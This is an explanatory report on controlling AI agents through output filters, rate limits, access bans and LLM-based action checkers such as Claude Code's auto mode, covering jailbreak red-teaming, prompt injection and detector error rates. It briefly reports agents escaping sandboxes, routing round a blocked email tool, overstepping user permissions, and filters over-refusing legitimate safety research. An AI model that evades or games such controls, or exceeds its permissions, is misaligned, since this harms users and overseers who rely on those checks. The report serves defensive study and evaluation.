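# How well output filters, rate limits and access bans control AI agents

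## AI agents and the controls that can be placed on them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. Besides answering with text, as a chatbot does, an agent can query a database, run a program, fill in a payment form or send an email. It keeps acting until it completes the task or stops to ask a person for something. Companies that supply agents, organisations that use them and owners of the websites they visit all restrict them from outside the model. Output filters check what an agent writes or is about to do, rate limits cap how often it may act, and access bans refuse it entry altogether.

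Definitions of "AI agent" vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) limits the term to a model that directs its own process instead of following a fixed script. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, likewise require that the model decide which actions to take, how many and in what order while the task runs. This makes agents hard to control. An engineer can inspect a fixed script in advance, but an agent given the same task twice may do it in two different ways.

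### From a request to a sent email

Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an employee who tells an agent to prepare a quarterly report and email it to a business partner. The agent may read the customer records, query the financial database, look up competitors' prices on the web, draw charts and send the report.

Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, manages the process. It first builds a prompt from the employee's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, with a description and the required input format for each. The model returns text, which may be a tool call that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a query for the quarter's sales. *How tool use works*, published by Anthropic, explains that the model never runs anything itself. Separate software runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. The harness then sends the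 longer conversation back to the model for its next response, and the loop normally ends when the model returns an ordinary message rather than a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that one turn could include hundreds of tool calls. The email is sent during this loop, before the employee receives the closing message.

An agent's execution path is the ordered series of steps it takes, and earlier steps can affect later ones. Sales figures read from the database enter the prompt the model later uses to write the email, so the email can leak them even though each step looks ordinary. Web pages also enter the prompt, and a competitor's page might contain text planted to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

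An AI model writes a tool call as text before the tool runs, so another program can inspect the call and block it. Customers can't always do this themselves. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and page fetching, on its own servers, and a customer who enables them usually learns what ran only afterwards. The customer can turn such a tool off but usually can't block an individual call.

### Who can step in, and where

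The model's provider receives every prompt and returns every response, so it can scan the text, limit the number of requests from an account, or close the account. But it doesn't see the whole task. Anthropic had no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions, and could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through. A person might also review the agent's work later without the provider knowing.

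The harness is closer to the agent's actions, because the calls that the customer's own software runs pass through it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, divides an agent into eight layers, several of which can hold restrictions. Rate limits apply where requests are sent to the model, tool lists and login credentials determine what the agent can reach, and permission rules determine which proposed actions go ahead. Every harness that Liu reviewed also caps the number of rounds in the loop. A control may not cover every tool in a product, however. Bolin writes that the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex applies only to the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

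The organisation that uses the agent owns the databases and the mail server, so it can withhold access to them whichever harness it has bought. It can also put a check on a single consequential action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) argues for leaving the agent's planning alone and requiring independent evidence before it does anything irreversible, which in the example is sending the email. Such a check would seldom interrupt anyone if Anthropic is right that only 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible, though that estimate rests on Claude's classification of isolated calls. However, the steps before the email may already include a violation, as Kaptein and colleagues point out in discussing human approval, and a check at the last step does not undo it.

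The operator of the competitor's website has the least information. It receives requests from a network address, under whatever name the agent gives, and knows nothing about the quarterly report. It can slow the requests down, require a login or refuse access. For the employee at the other end, *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) adds the screen as a place for control, which could, for instance, show the agent's plan or let the employee interrupt it halfway.

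### Content, quantity and identity

Output filters and action checks test the content of a step. An output filter is a program that reads what a model writes and blocks, reroutes or flags it. An action check, also called a guardrail or permission checker, allows or blocks a tool call before it runs. In the report task, an output filter might find a client's bank details in the draft, and an action check might block an email to an address outside the company. Both classify the step using a fixed rule or another language model, and can misclassify it.

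A rate limit caps how many actions or requests one identity may make in a given time, while a budget caps the total actions, money or tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure usage) that an agent may use on a task. Neither depends on the content of what the agent does. A limit of twenty emails an hour stops a flood of spam at the twenty-first message, but it allows a single email with the whole customer database attached. These limits therefore suit harms that need repetition.

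An access ban blocks a user, an agent or a class of agents from a model, a site or a setting. It depends on who is acting or where, so it requires no judgement about the act itself, but it stops harmless uses along with harmful ones. A ban has no effect when the banned party goes unrecognised, for example when a site's operator cannot tell that a visitor is an agent it has banned.

Withholding a tool from an agent is a control somewhere between a check and a ban. An agent without permission to use email cannot send any email, good or bad. Kaptein and colleagues describe this kind of access control as a rule that depends on the agent's identity and the type of action, but not on the action's content or anything that came before it.

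Three other safeguards often work alongside these controls. Training changes what a model tends to propose but does not make any proposal impossible. Sandboxing confines an agent's programs to a closed-off part of a computer or network, which limits what a bad action can affect. Human approval leaves the decision to a person, whose attention fades over time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests.

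### Misses and false blocks

A control that sorts the forbidden from the permitted can fail by letting a forbidden item through or by stopping a permitted one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measure the two failures separately:

Miss rate = forbidden actions allowed ÷ all forbidden actions

False-block rate = permitted actions blocked ÷ all permitted actions

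Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate means much alone, because a program that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false-block rate of 100%. An operator also needs to know what share of the blocks are correct. The two rates aren't enough to calculate that share, which also depends on how common forbidden actions are, known as the base rate.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a checker misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, a million actions would divide as follows.

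| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The checker catches 90 harmful actions and misses 10. It also stops about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in a hundred is correct. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

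*b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When the share of harmful actions, *b*, is tiny, the false-block rate, *f*, mostly determines what share of blocks are correct. Halving the miss rate to 5% catches five more harmful actions but leaves the share of correct blocks at about 0.9%. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 8%.

Computer security faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which twenty come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson expected security staff who saw so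 many false alarms to learn to ignore alarms, including the real ones.

A checker that looks usable on one set of cases can be hopeless on another where rogue agents are rarer. The best checker in *StepShield* (2026), a test of programs that detect rogue agents, caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test, which *StepShield* treats as a realistic share. At that share, 60% of the checker's alerts were correct. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 590 would be correct. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, expect successful hijacks, in which an agent pursues an attacker's goal, to be a small and unknown share of sessions. Assuming a share of 2%, they found that one of their detectors raised about twelve false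 alerts for every true one.

Those detectors only sent a finished session to an analyst. A checker that blocks an action interrupts work, and agents take many actions. With a 1% false-block rate, a session of 100 harmless actions has about a 63% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.99^100), and a session of 300 has a 95% chance. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 actions, the false-block rate would have to be around one in 2,000. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the errors cluster because the checker blocks the same harmless command every time, fewer sessions are affected, but those may not finish.

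Repetition also helps harmful actions get through. In the coding agents that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent receives a notice when a call is blocked and can then try something else. A checker with a 10% miss rate has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of stopping all of five independent attempts at the same aim, so at least one gets through 41% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent. Five versions of one action may all trip the same rule, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than independent attempts would. Anthropic gives an example from attacks on a model itself rather than on an outside filter. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. That is about 50 to 60 times the single-attempt risk, though less than the nearly 10% expected from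 100 independent attempts.

### Why a low error rate does not show that harm fell

A control's miss rate counts only the actions that reach it. Suppose an action check blocks the email in the report task, and the agent then writes a program that sends the message directly. Kaptein and colleagues give this as an example of an agent getting round a governed email tool, and warn more generally that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. The partner would still receive the email, but the check's log would contain only one forbidden call and one correct block.

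Criminologists and regulators call this problem displacement, meaning that blocked activity moves to another account, model, site or method. An agent can get around a control without hostile intent. Anthropic has observed Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and reports that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes around restrictions. People deliberately get around bans by opening a second account or switching to another company's model.

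Displacement can make a control much less effective without changing its miss rate. In the worked example, the checker stopped 90 of 100 harmful actions. If 60 of those 90 then happen by an unguarded route, the control has prevented only 30, though its miss rate is still 10%. Some blocked actions will not reappear, because another route may cost money or need skill, and some users and agents will give up. Measuring displacement requires comparing total harm with and without the control, across accounts and services that a single provider or website can seldom see.

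The other difficulty is with the test cases. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of programs that detect hijacked or misbehaving agents from records of their actions. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The researchers then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent records, and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No detector did better than chance, with scores between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the designs had scored 0.996 when the researchers trained and tested it on AgentDojo.

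They trace much of the gap to surface features, such as fixed attack phrases, that separate good from bad examples in one collection but not in another. A monitor built on a general language model, with no training on either collection, did carry over, scoring 0.93 on AgentDojo. But at a 2% attack rate, about nine in ten of that monitor's alerts would have been false under its standard decision rule.

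Test designers also have to decide what counts as forbidden, and the agent's user may never have written the rule down. When Yang and colleagues collected 143 actions in which coding agents overstepped their permitted scope, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one test task, an agent was asked to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets (numbered work items), but the request did not specify whose files. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved. When the ownership rule was added to the request, the checker blocked the same action. A miss rate measured on fully specified requests will therefore be too low for users who leave such rules out.

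## Filters on what a model writes

Anthropic uses output filters to stop its Claude models from giving information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* and paid outsiders to try to break it. They tested it on a chatbot that answered questions, where the harm comes from the text itself. With an AI agent, text that looks harmless can set off a harmful action, so the results apply only partly to agents.

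### From a written policy to a stopped reply

A filter of this kind starts with a policy that lists in plain language what the model may and may not write about. Anthropic calls this policy a constitution. The chemical-weapons policy allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibited help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted subjects, the filter would block much more harmless chemistry.

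To get training examples, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write questions and answers, some permitted by the policy and some forbidden. They translated and rephrased these to produce more, added versions disguised with known tricks, and mixed in ordinary harmless material. They then trained another language model, the classifier, on this collection to tell permitted text from forbidden text. If a new danger appears, the company can change the policy and generate new examples.

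One classifier checks the user's question, and another checks the reply while the model is writing it. After each token, the reply classifier estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If this estimate passes a set threshold, the software stops the reply. Because the classifier scores unfinished text, it can stop a reply that would have been harmless, and the stop cannot be undone.

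A provider can also respond to a high score by flagging the conversation for a person to review, or by sending the question to a weaker model that could do less damage. Several filters may check the same conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that run at the same time, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. Each extra filter may catch something the others miss, but it also adds false blocks.

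A filter can flag a reply and still fail to stop it in time. When outsiders tested the first version of Anthropic's filter, a software error let them receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier flagged a reply. That much of a chatbot's answer may be of little use, but it is enough for an agent's complete tool call.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 harmful replies and 10,000 harmless ones a score between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented, but any classifier whose scores for the two groups overlap behaves this way.

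| Threshold | Harmful replies missed (of 100) | Harmless replies blocked (of 10,000) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1,500 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the miss rate from 40% to 3% but raises the false-block rate from 0.05% to 15%. Engineers need a better classifier to lower both rates at once.

Anthropic's first prototype had a very cautious threshold. Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The most successful tester got six answers in full detail across all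 attempts. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

For the next version, the researchers first set limits on false blocks, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This filter raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%.

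These good results come from different filters. Human testers spent thousands of hours on the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but they did not attack the version with the low refusal rate, which also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons, the resulting filter refused about 1.74% of traffic. The paper therefore gives good evidence that a filter can either be very hard to break or rarely block harmless requests, but weaker evidence that one filter had achieved both by early 2025.

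### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a classifier that reads replies in isolation can miss text whose meaning depends on the question. They replaced it with one that reads each reply together with the conversation before it. Testers found fewer serious flaws per attempt in the new classifier, but it cost 50% more to run.

To save money, the researchers added a cheap first check that screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's models, traces this arrangement back to a 2001 system for recognising objects in pictures. A false alarm from the first check uses some computing time but does not interrupt the user, so engineers can set a low threshold for flagging conversations.

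In Anthropic's final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a second classifier, and the final score combined the results of both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tended to make different mistakes, which is why the combination did better than either alone.

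The study compared four systems. A high-risk flaw here is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older system, reading question and reply separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
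| Classifier that reads the whole conversation | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe (final design) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large, but the evidence that the final design is harder to break than the versions just before it is weak, because testers found only one flaw in it. If attempts were independent and the final design had the same underlying flaw rate as the two-stage version, testers would still have found at most one flaw about 48% of the time. At the older system's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time.

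Refusals also fell less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older system's rate was 0.073%.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one serious flaw took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. Testers in the reward programme had not found such a jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but specialists outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Better-equipped attackers may find jailbreaks that paid volunteers miss.

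Some attacks that get past a filter also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could look for methods that reduce the model's performance less.

A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, would seldom interrupt an agent on a task of 100 harmless steps, as long as its work resembled average Claude traffic. An agent working in a chemistry laboratory would be interrupted more often.

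### How long the safeguards hold

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to get past them. Its tests cover everything that protects a model, including the model's training to refuse, so they do not isolate the filter's effect. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025) says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

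*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the institute's testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's testing team, gives times from about 30 minutes to about five hours for the latest models, depending on the company. The time also depends on the subject, because companies have put most of their effort into preventing a few kinds of misuse. The team could get past the safeguards on less protected requests in about ten minutes. A provider's figure for biological weapons is therefore a poor guide to how the same model handles fraud or harassment.

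The six hours for ChatGPT and the 30 hours for Anthropic's filter are not comparable, because the testers, the questions and the definition of success all differed. Both figures measure the time to discover an attack, but reusing it may take no time until the provider notices and fixes the weakness.

Hours of human effort are also becoming a poorer measure. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its reward programme combined. The method was an automated system, tested against Anthropic's filters for biological weapons. The company can use such a system to repair flaws before release. An attacker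 with a similar system would need computing power and money, but far fewer hours of skilled work.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

A filter can also run after the reply has been sent. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation. The conversation is already in the computer's memory, so the assessment needs little extra computation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that the increase is less than 2% and that users do not see the exchange.

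On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they would equal the share of all misuse caught only if that classifier made no errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier correctly flags 800 of them. Self-assessment then catches 78% of the 800, or 624. Its catch rate for all misuse is between 62%, if it finds none of the other 200, and 82%, if it finds all of them. We can't tell from the published figure where in that range the true rate falls. The lower end is plausible because Claude learned to make these assessments from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to 凤凰网, Claude therefore misses the kinds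 of harm that Mythos Preview does not recognise.

However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US centre for missing and exploited children. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training material, Claude still flagged these kinds of misuse almost as often.

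A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic blocking if misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of flagged conversations would actually be harmful. Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with many serious flags to its safety staff, who may suspend them. A single mistaken flag therefore has little effect on an honest customer, and thousands of misuses by one customer are easy to notice.

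The company also tried self-assessment as a live filter, but it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which attempts it stopped and adjust. They get no such feedback when the assessment is hidden from them, but the first harmful replies then reach the user. If the user is running an agent, the agent may have finished acting by the time anyone reads the flag.

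O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method has a model judge a conversation that may just have fooled it. A small separate classifier understands less, but it has not been influenced by whatever persuaded Claude to cooperate. O'Shei expects companies to combine such self-checks with fixed limits that no model can get around by persuasion. The objection is even stronger when the model itself is the danger, because an agent that had learned to deceive its users could presumably deceive them in its self-assessment too.

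### The cost to legitimate users

A low average refusal rate can hide a high one for people who work close to a forbidden subject. Suppose that 1% of all traffic concerns biology and that every refusal falls on it. If the filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, it refuses 5% of the biology requests. Some of those refusals would be correct, but a biologist would be refused far more often than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

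Sending flagged questions to a weaker model means a mistaken flag does less harm, because the user still gets an answer. It also tempts the provider to lower the threshold for flagging, so that more harmless work is caught. Claude Fable 5 sent flagged queries to an older model, and in June 2026 researchers reportedly complained that it was rerouting queries from legitimate safety research. Such research is hard to tell from misuse by its text, since someone testing a safeguard may ask for the same thing as someone who wants to defeat it.

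Information about the user can lower the false-block rate without a change of threshold. 凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's self-assessment system, an administrator can add a note that a customer has permission to look for weaknesses in a particular piece of software. Claude then accepts work on that software but still flags attacks on anything else. This helps only customers whose claims somebody has checked.

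### Holding back models until the filters improve

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because its filters were too weak. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches and is to last until the classifiers improve. Eadicicco (2026) also reports the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. CyberScoop's article conflates it with a separate decision to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks, which Ortutay (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety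 concerns*.

A filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor. The expected harm from misuse is roughly

number of attempts × miss rate × harm per successful attempt

If a new model makes each successful attempt three times as harmful, the filter's miss rate has to fall to a third of its old value to keep the total harm the same. A more capable model may also attract more attempts. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them.

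Pausing the models' release until the filter is ready is a much blunter control than the filter itself, because it keeps everyone outside the company from using the models for legitimate purposes as well as harmful ones. People can still turn to another company's model, so how much harm the pause prevents depends partly on what competitors release in the meantime.

### A harmful project made of harmless requests

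Someone who plans to defraud businesses might ask a model for a polite payment reminder, a translation of it and a spreadsheet to track replies. Honest office workers ask for all of these every day. If the fraudster's payment reminder has the same text as theirs, a filter cannot separate the two at any threshold.

Some of the people who attacked Anthropic's first prototype tried breaking forbidden tasks into innocent-looking parts, and none of them obtained all ten answers. That is encouraging for the kind of harm the test covered. Each of the ten questions asked for specific dangerous knowledge that had to appear in some reply, where the filter could look for it, but the fraudster's project contains no such knowledge.

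Sharma and colleagues also offer, as an illustration, a simple model of long technical projects in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of success is about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent, and an attacker who can retry or find one missing answer in a library would do better. It also applies only when the filter can recognise the steps. If every step looks like office work, the chance of success is close to 100% at each step and for the whole project.

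A provider can do more if it links the requests. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a fraudster, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a fraudster as from anyone else. One such request raises the probability that its sender is a fraudster from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is too low to justify acting on. If each further request is independent evidence of the same strength, ten requests from the same sender raise the probability to about 9%, and fifteen raise it to about 77%. A filter that judges requests one at a time never gets beyond 0.02%. Linking doesn't help when a request is equally common among fraudsters and honest users, because even a thousand such requests leave the probability at 0.01%.

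Anthropic links requests by grouping flags each night. This works best when at least some parts of a project look suspicious enough to flag. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that the company opened for public testing in November 2026. The tool looks for misuse spread over many requests from business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep, and it leaves the data in the customer's own cloud storage. A provider otherwise cannot link requests that it has not stored.

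A person can still divide a project between two accounts or two companies' models, and then neither provider has the whole record. A provider also can't link the parts of a project if the traffic doesn't pass through its filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors' conversations for which a setting had switched off both blocking and logging.

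### When the harm lies in an action

An output filter can read an agent's tool calls as well as its messages. It can detect a program written to damage other computers. It can also detect an action the user has told the agent not to take, if the instruction and the action are both in the conversation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's self-assessment has flagged cases in which Claude, working as an agent, went beyond what its user had authorised.

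Many harmful actions leave no such sign in the text. In the quarterly report task, "Here are the third-quarter figures" is the right message to send to a business partner but a leak if it goes to a competitor. A filter can't distinguish the two without information about who owns the address. A command that deletes a database has the same text whether the database is a test copy or the only record of a company's customers. A filter also can't determine from a proposed tool call whether the action will succeed.

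A better classifier would not help a filter distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones when the text is identical. Suppose agents issue the same deletion command 1,000 times, with the same surrounding text, and ten of those commands target the wrong database. The filter gives all 1,000 the same score, so any threshold either allows them all, including the ten mistakes, or blocks them all, including the 990 harmless commands. The filter can separate the two groups only if it has more information, such as a list of the databases that the agent may delete.

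Timing also matters more for agents. A live filter can stop a chatbot halfway through a dangerous explanation and withhold the rest, but if it stops an agent at the twentieth step, the first nineteen have already happened. The text that triggers the filter may be a summary of the damage. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests used a chatbot and a fixed set of questions, and that performance in other settings remains an open question. For an agent, a check has to run before each tool call and use some information about what the call will affect.

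## Checks on what an agent is about to do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 the company described auto mode, in which a second language model checks risky tool calls and approves or blocks them in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. A later release extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In tests, auto mode's miss rate has ranged from 5.7% to 81%, depending largely on what the testers counted as forbidden.

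### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that first decide which calls go to a classifier. Calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, go ahead without further checks. So do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The classifier checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the classifier.

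The classifier is a general language model (at first Claude Sonnet 4.6) that follows written instructions. The instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or sending data to a service the user never mentioned. In a quick first stage, the model answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer.

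The model that checks an action also has to compare it with the user's request. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the user had requested. Under auto mode's instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is forbidden until the user approves it.

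The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore cannot persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a web page does not reach it directly. Anthropic also found that the checker detected overreach better without this material. However, the checker lacks some relevant facts as a result. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the checker cannot determine whose job that is. Anthropic has since begun to supply a few such facts separately, such as whether an upload's destination is public.

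After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended. This limits an agent's retries, but Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on real overreach, and at that rate at least one of three independent attempts would get through 43% of the time.

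### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic's March figures come from three sets of tool calls. The 10,000 ordinary calls and the 52 overreaching actions came from its own staff. Each overreaching action had either been refused by an employee or come to light afterwards. The company generated the third set, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, ordinary calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic leaks |
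|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release calls that the quick stage has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but adds misses. Auto mode would hardly be usable without it. At the quick stage's false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 checked calls on average. The reasoning stage lowers the rate to 0.4%, which raises that average to about 5,000 calls.

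The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the checker missed about nine. The true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it might have taken a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

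*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, also suggests that the user's words strongly influence the checker. When the user's own message contained the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call tested. This is convenient for users who know what they are asking for, but it offers little protection from a careless request. Anthropic makes an exception for sending code or secrets to outsiders, which the checker is meant to refuse even if the user asks for it.

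### Human approval as a baseline

Auto mode could miss a sixth of overreaching actions and still be safer than what it replaced. By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users had stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval.

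To measure human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

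Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers had stopped only six. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%. At least in this experiment, adding a tired human reviewer to the checker would have made almost no difference.

People do better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They reviewed only eighteen requests, described in everyday language, and should have refused more than a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers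 had to spot one bad command among many routine ones. Neither group had anything of their own at stake, so a lack of personal stakes alone cannot explain why the testers did so much worse.

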